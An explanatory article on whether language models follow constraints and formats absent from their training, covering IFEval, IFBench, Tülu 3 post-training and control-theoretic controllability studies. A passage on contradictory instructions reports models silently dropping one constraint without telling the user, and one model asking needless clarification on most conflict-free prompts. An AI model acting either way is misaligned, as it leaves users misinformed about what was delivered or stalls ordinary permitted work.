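# Can language models follow constraints and formats they were not trained on?

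## What constraints are and how models learn to follow them

Language models are programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt. Users usually want that text to meet certain constraints, such as a specific length, a particular language, or a layout that another program can read. Researchers call the ability to meet these constraints instruction following. Developers train models on many such constraints, but the ability may or may not extend to constraints that were absent from the training.

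*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example prompt that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on getting a good night's sleep. The blog post on sleep is the request, written x, which is the task the user wants done. The minimum length is a constraint, written c, which is a condition the response must meet besides doing the task. The model receives both and returns a response, y. The response can satisfy only one of them, as an excellent 250-word post about sleep or a 400-word post about gardening would.

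A short program, called a verifier, can check whether y meets this constraint by counting the words. It needs two settings, a relation ("at least") and a number (400). With "around" and 450, the same program checks a different constraint. Both constraints come from one constraint template, a constraint with blanks to fill, in this case "answer with at least / around / at most N words". A single template yields hundreds of constraints, so even a very familiar template can contain a number the model has never seen.

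Constraints on the structure or syntax of the output are called formats. For example, a user may want the whole response in JSON, a notation for data that other programs read, or the title inside double angle brackets. Small errors tend to matter more in formats than in other constraints. A blog post that falls ten words short is still usable, but one missing bracket can stop a program from reading the JSON.

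### Hard and soft constraints

Code can check a hard constraint, such as a minimum word count, but a soft constraint needs judgment. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives "write with a funny tone" as an example, because the standard for meeting it is unclear. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a response is funny without either being wrong.

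Researchers score soft constraints in several ways, all of which depend on a judge who can make mistakes. Human judges are slow and expensive, so many tests use a second language model instead. FollowBench, a 2024 test with constraints on content, situation and style among others, does this, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) relies on it for instructions that code cannot check. Other tests break each instruction into small requirements and check each one with a yes-or-no question. According to *LIFT* (2026), InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 such requirements. Smaller questions leave less room for disagreement, but a judge still has to answer them.

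The border between hard and soft constraints is not sharp. Zhou and colleagues discuss an instruction to end an email with the line "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that line in bold, the raw text gains asterisks, and a program that compares the two strings will record a failure where most readers would see none. Users can often turn a soft constraint into a hard one, for example by replacing "keep it short" with "at most 50 words". The new version is easy to check but not quite equivalent, since a 50-word answer can still ramble. Much of the research deals with hard constraints because a verifier takes very little compute to run and gives the same result every time. The findings from this research may not fully carry over to soft constraints.

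### From predicting text to following instructions

Training begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model reads an enormous amount of text while an algorithm adjusts its internal weights, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports 22 trillion training tokens for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. The resulting model continues text plausibly. Given the prompt about sleep, it may write the blog post, or it may add four more writing assignments, because pages with lists of assignments exist too. The training objective does not directly favor a response that meets the user's constraint.

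Post-training, the training that turns this model into an assistant, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good response and continue the next-token training on these pairs. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete recipe, including the data, in *Tülu 3*. Their SFT set has about 940,000 prompts, including 29,980 they created to teach hard constraints. To create these, they started with 33 handwritten instructions and had GPT-4o generate new ones from the viewpoints of invented people. The constraints cover the 25 types in IFEval, the test Zhou and colleagues introduced.

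Preference training directly teaches a model what to avoid, which fine-tuning on good examples does not. Each training example contains two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model. Lambert and colleagues created 354,192 examples for this stage by generating responses with their own fine-tuned model and other models, then having pairs of them compared.

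Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does away with both the model answer and the comparison. The model writes its own response to a prompt, a verifier checks it, and the model earns a fixed reward if the response passes (10 in Tülu 3) and nothing if it fails. An algorithm then shifts the weights toward responses that earn more. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the copy from which it started, the quantity to maximize is the average, over the model's own responses, of

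v(x, c, y) − β · KL( π(y | x, c) ‖ π_ref(y | x, c) )

where v is the reward. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting copy, and β sets the price of moving. The price serves a purpose. When Lambert and colleagues lowered β, the model drifted further, and its average score over a broad set of tests typically fell even where the rewards went up. About half of their roughly 30,000 RLVR prompts carried constraints, with a verifier for each template, and the rest were mathematics problems.

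Liquid AI's October 2026 model was still trained in this order, with supervised fine-tuning on 1.75 trillion tokens followed by reinforcement learning on many domains at once, including structured outputs.

### IFEval and the common method

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, released IFEval in November 2023. Its prompts contain constraints from a list of templates, and a program checks each constraint. Later tests and training sets copied this pattern. *LIFT* calls IFEval the first benchmark to make instruction following measurable, which is generous, since Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on instructions that involve counting.

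The test has 541 prompts and 25 templates. Some templates concern length or keywords, such as a word that must appear N times. Others require a response entirely in lowercase, without commas, in a given language or in JSON. The researchers built each prompt by first attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple request. Random choice produces impossible combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They then had the remaining prompts rephrased, because a model might otherwise do well only on one wording. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

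Strict scoring runs the verifier on the unchanged response. Loose scoring runs it on eight versions, which are the original and every combination of deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic type, the first line and the last line. The response passes if any version does. The email about the cake therefore passes, as does a response that fails the strict check only because it opens with a line such as "Sure, here it is". Loose scoring can also pass responses that really do break the constraint. If the limit is 100 words and the response has 105, deleting an eight-word opening line makes it pass. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

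Either version can score whole prompts, which pass only if every constraint is met, or single constraints. The same set of GPT-4 responses from late 2023 scored 76.9% on prompts under strict scoring and 85.4% on single constraints under loose scoring, so an "IFEval score" reported without further detail can be ambiguous by more than eight points. Every version measures constraint satisfaction, the share of prompts or constraints that pass. None checks whether the response answers the request, so the 400 words about gardening would get full marks.

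Lambert and colleagues released their model after each stage of training, so its IFEval scores also give a rough idea of what each stage contributes. Each figure is the percentage of prompts the model passed under loose scoring.

| Tülu 3 model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 70 billion parameters | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| 405 billion parameters | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

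Preference training produced most of the improvement in the smallest model, and RLVR added about a point or less at each size. These results don't show which method is more effective, because they come from a single recipe in which RLVR came last and had the least left to improve. The models had also trained on the same 25 types of constraint that the test uses.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5 in 2025. Alibaba Cloud's comparison, published with its Qwen3.5 models, lists GPT-5.2 at 94.8, Gemini 3 Pro at 93.5 and Claude 4.5 Opus at 90.9. By October 2026, Liquid AI was reporting 96.66 for its 1.7-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a phone. Now that a model this small and the largest commercial systems all score near the maximum, the test is no longer much use for comparing how well they follow instructions.

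### From control codes to ordinary language

Researchers were trying to steer generated text before chat assistants. CTRL, a model that Salesforce researchers released in 2019, was trained on texts that each began with a control code, a label for the kind of text that followed. A user who put the code for reviews before a prompt got something like a review. PPLM, from the same year, left the language model's weights unchanged and added an attribute classifier, a small model that recognizes a property such as positive sentiment. At each step of generation, PPLM adjusted the language model's internal state to raise the classifier's score.

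Both systems offered a fixed list of attributes, and the lists in this field were short. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reviewed 110 papers that proposed a new model or method of control, and found that sentiment, topic and required keywords were the most common targets. When they ran 12 techniques on the same data with the same measures, the results differed substantially from the published ones and were mostly worse. Part of the difficulty is that sentiment is a soft constraint. Different papers had used different classifiers to decide whether a text was positive, and classifiers can give very different results. Counting words avoids this problem, which helps explain why IFEval's approach became popular.

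In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that methods that act during generation may need a new classifier or specially designed features for a new constraint, and can also slow generation and lower the quality of the text. They stated the constraints in words instead. They took ordinary sentences from the web, used standard language-processing tools to identify which constraints each sentence already satisfied, and wrote those constraints as instructions. For example, a 12-word sentence becomes the right answer to an instruction to write between 10 and 15 words. They produced a million such pairs for each of five categories (keywords, syntax, meaning, style and length) and fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on them.

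They also kept three constraints (political slant, humor and politeness) out of the training to test whether the model could follow a constraint from its description. They report strong generalization to unseen constraints when the prompt includes a few examples. The test was fairly easy, since the training included formality, which is closely related to politeness.

The question of arbitrary constraints hardly comes up when a model accepts only a fixed list of attributes. CTRL's users could choose only among its codes, and a developer who wanted another attribute knew that it meant more training. Users who write instructions in ordinary language have no such list. They can type a condition that nobody has written before, such as requiring exactly two questions for every five statements. The model will return something whether or not its training included anything similar, and the response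 may look equally fluent either way.

A high IFEval score does not show whether a model can follow constraints it wasn't trained on. IFEval's 25 constraint templates have been public since 2023, and Tülu 3 shows that developers can train on them directly. A model could score 95% because it works out what each constraint requires, or because it has practiced those 25 extensively. Liquid AI's model gives some reason to suspect practice, since it scores 96.66 on IFEval but 73.03 on IFBench, a later test that uses held-out constraint types to counter this kind of overfitting.

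Developers who want a model to meet an unfamiliar constraint can change the prompt, the training or the decoder, which is the software that picks each next token from the model's probabilities. For the blog post about sleep, they could state the minimum length in the prompt and perhaps include an example of the right length. In training, they could reward responses that pass the word counter. They could also make the decoder block the token that ends the response until the count reaches 400. Constrained decoding similarly blocks tokens that would break a grammar, so the model cannot produce broken JSON. Blocking the end token guarantees 400 words if the model has room to write them, but the model may repeat itself for the last 150.

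## What it means for a model to be controllable

Suppose a user wants sentences of an exact length, between 1 and 10 words. Calling a language model controllable in this respect can mean four different things.

A sentence length is producible if the model ever writes sentences of that length, and reachable if some prompt gets the model to do so. It is controllable if such a prompt exists for any starting context, whether the chat is empty or already contains a long argument about football. The model is calibrated if it writes the length the user plainly asked for, such as seven words when the user asks for seven.

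A model can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a model that ignored every request and picked a length at random would still write sentences of all ten lengths from every starting context, but the user could not choose the length.

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between what a model can produce and what people can get it to produce. The researchers showed people an output the model had already produced and asked them to prompt the same model to reproduce it. In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 pictures from ten image generators, with five attempts at each. Other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures don't carry over to simple constraints, because a picture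 is much harder to describe than a sentence length, but the researchers found similar results in a smaller study of language models.

### Dialogue as a control process

Control theory is the engineering study of how to push a system, such as an aircraft, toward a desired state. Several researchers have applied it to language models, but according to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), the early accounts either made strong assumptions or offered no guarantees. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Apple, assumes almost nothing about the model and treats it as a sealed box that takes in text and returns text.

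A conversation starts from an opening text s₀. At each turn the user sends a message u, and the model φ returns a response y that depends on everything so far:

y_t = φ(s₀, y₁, …, y_{t−1}; u₀, …, u_{t−1}),  z_t = h(y_t)

The function h measures the property of interest. For sentence length it is a word counter, and z_t is the number of words. The reachable set from an opening s₀ contains every value that some sequence of allowed messages produces at turn t:

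R_t(s₀) = { z : some u₀, …, u_{t−1} in U give z_t = z }

U is the set of messages the user may send. An output length that no plain request produces might still be reachable if U also contains cleverer prompts. For properties on a continuous scale, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, Cheng and colleagues allow an error margin γ and divide the scale into bins.

A value is controllable in the strict sense only if it lies in the reachable set of every opening. A single odd opening can rule a value out, so the paper also defines the α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. Its example has four openings (an empty chat, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey") and ten allowed messages, each a request for a sentence of a particular length from 1 to 10. Suppose lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings, not necessarily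 the same three. These four lengths are then α-controllable for α = 0.25, although none is controllable in the strict sense.

### How many conversations to sample

Nobody can try every message from every opening, so Cheng and colleagues start from one opening, draw m random sequences of user messages, run the conversations and record the values. They then need to know how large m must be before a value's absence is evidence that the model rarely or never produces it from that opening.

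Take a value that appears with probability at least p. A single conversation misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and all m conversations miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. If there are N possible values, the chance of missing at least one such value is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and noting that N values need at least N samples, gives

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

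For sentence lengths, N is 10. With p = δ = 0.05, the second term is log(0.005) / log(0.95), or 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. If none of the 104 contains a seven-word sentence, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty conversations of this kind would produce one. This is weaker than saying the model can't write one, because an output that turns up once in a hundred tries counts as unreachable here.

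Cheng and colleagues tested this bound on the formality of text from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. The bound again required 104 samples. They used 10,000 responses to approximate the ground truth and repeated the procedure 200 times. The guarantee held, but about 40 samples would have been enough.

A similar argument gives the number of openings. The estimate of the controllable set keeps only the values that the model reached from all k sampled openings. A value that fewer than 1 − α of openings can reach survives this with probability at most (1 − α)^k, which leads to

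k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ_C is the chance of exceeding that limit. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ)^k, because the sampling from each opening must also succeed, so δ has to be far smaller than 0.05. With the paper's settings (α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 95% overall confidence) and the permitted error split about evenly between the two bounds, the user needs 64 openings and 198 conversations from each, or about 12,700 in total.

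This bound limits only the mistake of calling a value controllable when it isn't. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate never excludes a controllable value, but that is not true when α is above zero. In the example with four greetings, sampling all four would eliminate the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8, although all belong to the α-controllable set. A length that 95% of openings can reach would remain in the estimate after 64 sampled openings only about 4% of the time. The method can therefore make a model look less controllable than the definition implies.

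### Experiments on small models

The main experiment tested how well three open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, could match a requested level of formality. The first message asked for a story with a formality chosen at random between 0 and 100%, and a classifier scored the result. If the score did not match the request, an automatic reply stated the requested and actual formality and asked for another try, for up to five turns. In half of the set-ups, the first message also included five examples, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% formality.

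Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable after five turns, and all tended toward formal text. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. One turn with examples gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but narrower coverage for SmolLM3-3B.

Even with feedback, the scores often overshot the target instead of settling on it. In one printed conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for a formality score of 96.31% and wrote a passage that scored 99.72%. After being told four times that its answer was too formal, it was still changing a word or two of "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", and its fifth answer was identical to its second. The miss was well within the study's tolerance of 10 points, but the feedback did almost nothing to reduce it.

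The researchers then compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without giving them examples. Coverage kept rising with size, but calibration improved mostly among the smallest models and then leveled off. At 14 billion parameters, the mean distance between requested and delivered formality was still about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing formality at random would give 1/3, the average distance between two numbers drawn uniformly from that range. A model that ignored the request and always wrote at 0.5 would also score 0.25.

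This poor result is partly due to the task. People don't agree on what 37% formal means, and without examples the model has no information about the classifier's scale. With five examples, Qwen3-4B's median error fell to 0.09.

Requests for a given length or parity are clear. The models again had five examples and up to five turns. Asked for a string of 1 to 10 characters, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B mostly returned the right length, and Gemma3-4B had the best coverage, at 80% of the lengths. Writing sentences with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, was harder. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B only 7%, often returning stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

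Qwen3-4B did perfectly when asked for an odd or an even number. SmolLM3-3B was nearly perfect on average but was not controllable under the test, which means that from at least one opening it produced only odd or only even numbers. High average accuracy can hide this failure. A model can also produce the full range of outputs without following requests. Two image generators covered every level of color saturation, but the correlation between the requested and the actual level was below 0.1. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* singles out this gap as the starkest in the study.

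Each of these tasks measures only one property, so other changes to the text go unmeasured. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite passages and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length together. They distinguish miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) from side effects (changes nobody requested). Models asked for harder text tended to make it more formal too. Llama 3.3 70B (late 2024) missed the target by more when a request went against this tendency (harder but less formal) than when it went along with it, by 0.535 versus 0.404 on the study's measure of distance. The Qwen3 models (2025) showed a similar pattern.

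Chang and colleagues also tested whether a model could produce better rewrites at all. They sampled several rewrites from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one closest to the goal. The best of four had a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 of a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could write what the user wanted but rarely did so on the first try. In a simpler version of the task with two properties, reinforcement learning on the error itself cut the small model's mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, while the best of 128 samples had reached only 0.210. Side effects remained about as large as before.

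### Prompts that no user would write

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues applied control theory to a narrower problem in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). They took a snippet of Wikipedia text, chose a target for the next token and searched for a short prompt that, placed before the snippet, would make the target the model's top choice. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of such problems if at most a fraction ε of them cannot be solved with a prompt of k tokens or fewer.

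With prompts of up to ten tokens, the search could make each of three models (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b) produce the token that actually came next in over 97% of 5,000 cases. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens that were already most likely. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole likelihood ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed prompts that work.

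The paper also proves a limit in the other direction, for a single layer of self-attention, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. A desired output is out of reach of every prompt of k tokens if, at any position,

‖Y_⊥‖ > k γ

Here Y_⊥ is the part of the layer's output that comes from the fixed text alone and points away from the target. The number γ limits how much each prompt token can offset. It depends on the layer's weights and the fixed text, and is unrelated to the error margin above. If Y_⊥ is too large, a short prompt cannot cancel it, and doubling the prompt's length at most doubles how much it can cancel. A whole model has many such layers with other components between them, so a user cannot tell from the theorem which sentences are out of reach.

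The models in these experiments are now old, and the targets were single tokens. GenCtrl has since extended the approach to whole responses over several turns, using ordinary requests instead of optimized prompts. This change matters because optimizing a prompt can produce gibberish. Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that unintelligible strings can replace many ordinary prompts and produce similar behavior, and that these strings also work on other models.

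This hardly seems like control by the user, because the search requires the target text in advance. A user who already has the right seven-word sentence could type it and ask the model to repeat it. Prompts like that can produce nearly any text, but they don't give the user control over sentence length. For that, the user needs a way to get from the constraint to a prompt without knowing the answer.

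A strange prompt can still give the user control. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a suffix that makes the model count down as it writes. For a seven-word sentence, the model prints the number 7 in angle brackets, then a word, then 6, then another word, and stops at 0. The markers replace internal counting, which models cannot do reliably. The suffix gives the user control because anyone can reuse it for another length, although someone has to delete the markers afterward.

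Results on reachability are still useful to developers. If a good output is reachable but rare, training can make it more common. If no prompt reaches it, rewording the request won't help. However, a result about one kind of input may not apply to another. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for almost any output of a modern language model, some input produces it. But their inputs are arbitrary lists of numbers fed in directly, not typed words, and the proof gives no practical way to find them. Developers with access to a model's internals can also alter its activations, the numbers it computes while generating. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, this almost surely produces internal states that no typed prompt can reproduce. A prompt might still produce the same text through different internal states, but a developer's success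 with this method doesn't show that users could do the same with a prompt.

### How far the guarantees go

The largest language model in the GenCtrl experiments has 14 billion parameters, and The Decoder notes that the study left out the frontier models many people use daily. Coverage rose with model size, so larger models would probably do better. A 3-billion-parameter model's trouble with odd and even numbers is weak evidence about frontier models.

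A more lasting limit is that each guarantee holds only for the openings, messages and measure that the tester chose. The openings in these experiments were short conversation starters unrelated to the task. A tester would have to sample again to cover differently worded requests or openings that contain a long contract.

Combining constraints quickly increases the number of conversations needed. Ten sentence lengths and ten levels of formality make 100 combinations, and a third property with ten levels makes 1,000. If those 1,000 combinations were equally common, each would appear in only one conversation in 1,000, so p has to shrink too. If p stays at half of each combination's share, as in the example with ten lengths, the bound rises from 104 conversations to 1,517 for two properties and 19,803 for three, all from a single opening. Cheng and colleagues note that real properties often vary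 together, which reduces the number of combinations that matter, and they suggest coarser categories where the number is still too large. With only pass and fail, 72 conversations are enough, but the result then covers one constraint.

Sampling cannot show whether a model can follow arbitrary constraints, because it requires a finite list of values and a program that measures them. Testers cannot supply either for a constraint that nobody has thought of yet. They can sample from the constraints they know how to write and hope that the rest are similar.

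### Constraints that no response can meet

Some constraints have no solution, so no model can follow all of them. For example, no three-word sentence contains the phrase "I hope this message finds you well". A sensible definition of controllability must cover only constraints for which at least one response would pass the verifier.

Distinguishing impossible instructions from difficult ones takes care. *SEIF* (2026), a training method that filters out contradictory instructions, classifies constraints as conflicting only if the contradiction is provable. A tight word limit on a dense subject is difficult but not contradictory. Asking for one sentence in three paragraphs is contradictory, and so is asking for a text entirely in lowercase with one uppercase word. The input can also make a task impossible, for example when a user asks the model to extract three phone numbers from a letter that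 contains only one, without adding anything.

Two constraints can each be easy to follow alone but impossible to follow together. The benchmark in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) uses 36 constraint templates and rejects nine pairs of them regardless of the values that fill the blanks. One pair combines a ban on digits with a numbered list. Another requires JSON with certain keys and forbids a letter that the keys contain. A program can look up pairs like these in a list, but users who write their own constraints have no such check.

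When instructions contradict each other, a model can't follow them all, so the best it can do is point out the conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictions to 100 detailed instructions, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences that also has at least ten. Strong models were good at detecting conflicts when asked directly whether an instruction contained one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 91.5% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms.

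When the researchers only asked the models to carry out the instructions, most did not mention the conflict. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the response without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, did best but mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. Models that went ahead were more likely to obey the later of the two conflicting constraints, so a user who asked for five sentences and then for at least ten could get ten without learning that the model had dropped the first condition.

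Telling the models to look for conflicts and ask about them helped, but GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 40% of the instructions without a conflict, as well as 96% of those with one. He and colleagues tried this only on models from 2024.

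## Tests with constraints the model was not trained on

A constraint can be more or less new to a model. Suppose a model's post-training covered word limits, keywords and JSON, but none of the constraints in the right-hand column below. Some of the constraints in that column are much closer to its training than others.

| Degree of newness | What the model practiced | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
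| New wording | "Answer with at most 100 words" | "Keep it to a hundred words or fewer" |
| New value in a known template | Limits between 100 and 500 words | A limit of 37 words |
| New combination | A word limit in some prompts, a ban on commas in others | Both in one prompt |
| New template in a known category | "Use the word *sleep* three times" | "Make *sleep* the fourth word of the second sentence" |
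| New category | Lengths, keywords and layouts | "Copy words 12 to 20 of my message" |
| Syntax defined only in the prompt | JSON | "Put each tip between tildes, then its priority from 1 to 3 in curly brackets" |

The order is rough and does not rank constraints by difficulty. For example, a request for exactly 1,003 words only changes the value in a length constraint, but it is harder to follow than a request to copy nine words from the prompt.

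The category a constraint belongs to also depends on who does the sorting. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set, IFBench, and a training set, IFTrain, and grouped the templates of both into categories. One IFBench template requires a keyword in the nth sentence and is listed under sentences. IFTrain has almost the same template, which also fixes the keyword's position within the sentence, but it is listed under keywords. Going by the labels, a model trained on the IFTrain template would be facing a new category when tested on the IFBench one.

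"Unseen" means only that a constraint was absent from post-training. Pretraining on web text covers so much that few constraints are entirely new to a model. For example, IFBench asks for a story whose 26 sentences start with the letters of the alphabet in order, and people wrote texts like this long before language models existed.

### Checking that a constraint is new

A tester needs access to a model's training data to know that a constraint is absent from it. Developers of closed models don't publish this data, and many developers who release a model's weights don't either. Lambert and colleagues published their data, so they could say which tests were unseen for Tülu 3, but they note that they could not verify this for the other models they compared. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways training data can spoil a test, says that the truthful answer for closed models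 is often "unknown".

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a model was trained on a test, but they can almost never prove that it wasn't. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which have had no post-training, reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A model that fails to reproduce a question may still have been trained on a paraphrase of it, or on thousands of similar questions.

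*Benchmark Contamination* calls this last case distributional. The test items are new, but their pattern is so common in the training data that the model can bypass the reasoning the test is supposed to measure. Tests of constraints are especially open to this problem because a developer who has the templates can generate any number of new prompts without copying any from the test.

Users can get around the problem by inventing a syntax themselves. An existing model cannot have trained on a syntax that was just invented, although it may have trained on a similar one.

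### From IFEval-OOD to IFBench

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues built an early test of how well Tülu 3's performance on IFEval would carry over to unseen constraints. They called it IFEval-OOD, for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. It has 52 constraints, none of them in IFEval. Some came from a group of researchers they asked for ideas, and they wrote the rest themselves.

Five of the six categories cover counts, ratios, sentences, words and formats. The researchers combined each constraint in these categories with ten user messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. People then checked whether each message was compatible with its constraint. For example, a message that asks for a paraphrase of one sentence without any names is not compatible with a constraint to mention at least 23 people. The sixth category contains complete handwritten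 prompts, such as a request for 14 rows of comma-separated product data.

The scores were far below those on IFEval. Each figure is the percentage of prompts the model passed.

| Tülu 3 model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, after SFT | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| 8 billion, after DPO | 81.1 | 23.9 |
| 8 billion, after RLVR | 82.4 | 24.3 |
| 70 billion, after SFT | 82.1 | 26.8 |
| 70 billion, after DPO | 82.6 | 26.4 |
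| 70 billion, after RLVR | 83.2 | 27.8 |

Some of the training carried over. Between the first and last stage, the smaller model gained 9.6 points on IFEval and 6.7 on the new constraints. Size helped little, since the finished 70-billion-parameter model scored only 3.5 points higher than the smaller one. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored highest of the models compared, at 34.5%. Lambert and colleagues suspected that models with high IFEval scores were overfitting to its 25 templates.

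IFBench, which several of the same researchers released in July 2025, extends this test. It has 58 constraints and adds a seventh category, copying, with tasks such as repeating the words between two positions in the prompt. All six example constraints that Lambert and colleagues published reappear unchanged, so part of the test had been public since November 2024.

Pyatkin and colleagues again combined most constraints with WildChat messages, but this time they used messages absent from the public release, so both the request and the constraint are new. Each of the 300 prompts has one or two constraints, and people checked every prompt. Scoring works as in IFEval.

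In the test's single-turn setting, the model receives the request and the constraint together. In the multi-turn setting, the conversation already contains the request and a response, and the user asks the model to rewrite that response to meet the constraint. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 45.9% of single-turn prompts and 71.7% of multi-turn ones after the same training. The two settings use different prompts, so this gap does not prove that rewriting a response is easier than meeting the constraint in the first response.

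The Tülu 3 DPO model scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, all leading models at the time, also scored below 50% on IFBench. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was an exception and did better than even the models the researchers had trained specifically to follow constraints.

### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from these scores that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and can't generalize well to others. But the researchers also set out to include challenging constraints, so models may score lower on IFBench because it is harder than IFEval rather than because its constraints are less familiar.

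Many of its constraints look hard. One allows only words whose length is a prime number. Another requires alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, and a third asks for three sentences with the same number of characters and no words in common. Models read and write tokens instead of letters, and tokens don't directly show how many letters or syllables a word has. Other constraints need planning. If the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next, the model has to end every sentence with a word that can also start one.

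The scores by category fit this explanation. On IFEval, the Tülu 3 DPO model passed 94.2% of the constraints on layout, 82.9% of those on letter case, 79.3% on keywords and 68.6% on length. On IFBench, it passed 45.3% in the counting category and 35.2% in the format category, but only 13.3% in the sentence category and 7.0% in the words category. The sentence and words categories contain most of the constraints that need planning.

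Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, because some of IFBench's constraints are easy. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. The model still passed only about a third of the format constraints, but that category also includes harder ones, such as quotes nested three deep and brackets nested five deep, so the figure is hard to interpret.

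A better clue comes from an experiment in which Lambert and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning of their small Tülu 3 model without the prompts based on invented people, which include those for IFEval's constraints. The IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but the IFEval-OOD score barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0. Training on tens of thousands of examples of IFEval's 25 templates had therefore made no measurable difference to how well the model followed the 52 in IFEval-OOD.

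In the same experiment, the model scored 55 points lower on IFEval-OOD than on IFEval when trained with the extra data, and 36 points lower when trained without it. Practice on IFEval's own constraints thus accounts for roughly 20 points of the gap, or a little over a third. The rest could be because IFEval-OOD's constraints are harder, or because IFEval's are more familiar from other sources, since ordinary users often ask for a certain length or a numbered list and rarely for words of prime length. These figures come from one small model after its first stage of post-training, so the split may be quite different for other models or at later stages.

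### Experiments that vary only the training constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues ran three experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of a constraint being new to the model. In each, they trained the Tülu 3 DPO model further with RLVR and varied only the constraints used in that training.

In the first, they changed the numbers in the blanks. For the template "at most N sentences", for instance, they trained on limits from 20 to 40 and tested on limits from 1 to 20. They also trained models on the test range itself and on a wider range that included it. The model trained on the separate range consistently scored lowest on IFEval. Training on the wider range worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better.

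The templates and the test stayed the same, so a harder test cannot explain the result. But using separate ranges for training and testing also changes what the model can learn. Most answers to everyday questions have fewer than 35 sentences, so a model can meet that limit by answering as usual, and the verifier then rewards answers that the limit did not affect. Meeting a limit of three sentences requires a deliberately short answer. The lower score may reflect this weaker training as well as the unfamiliar numbers.

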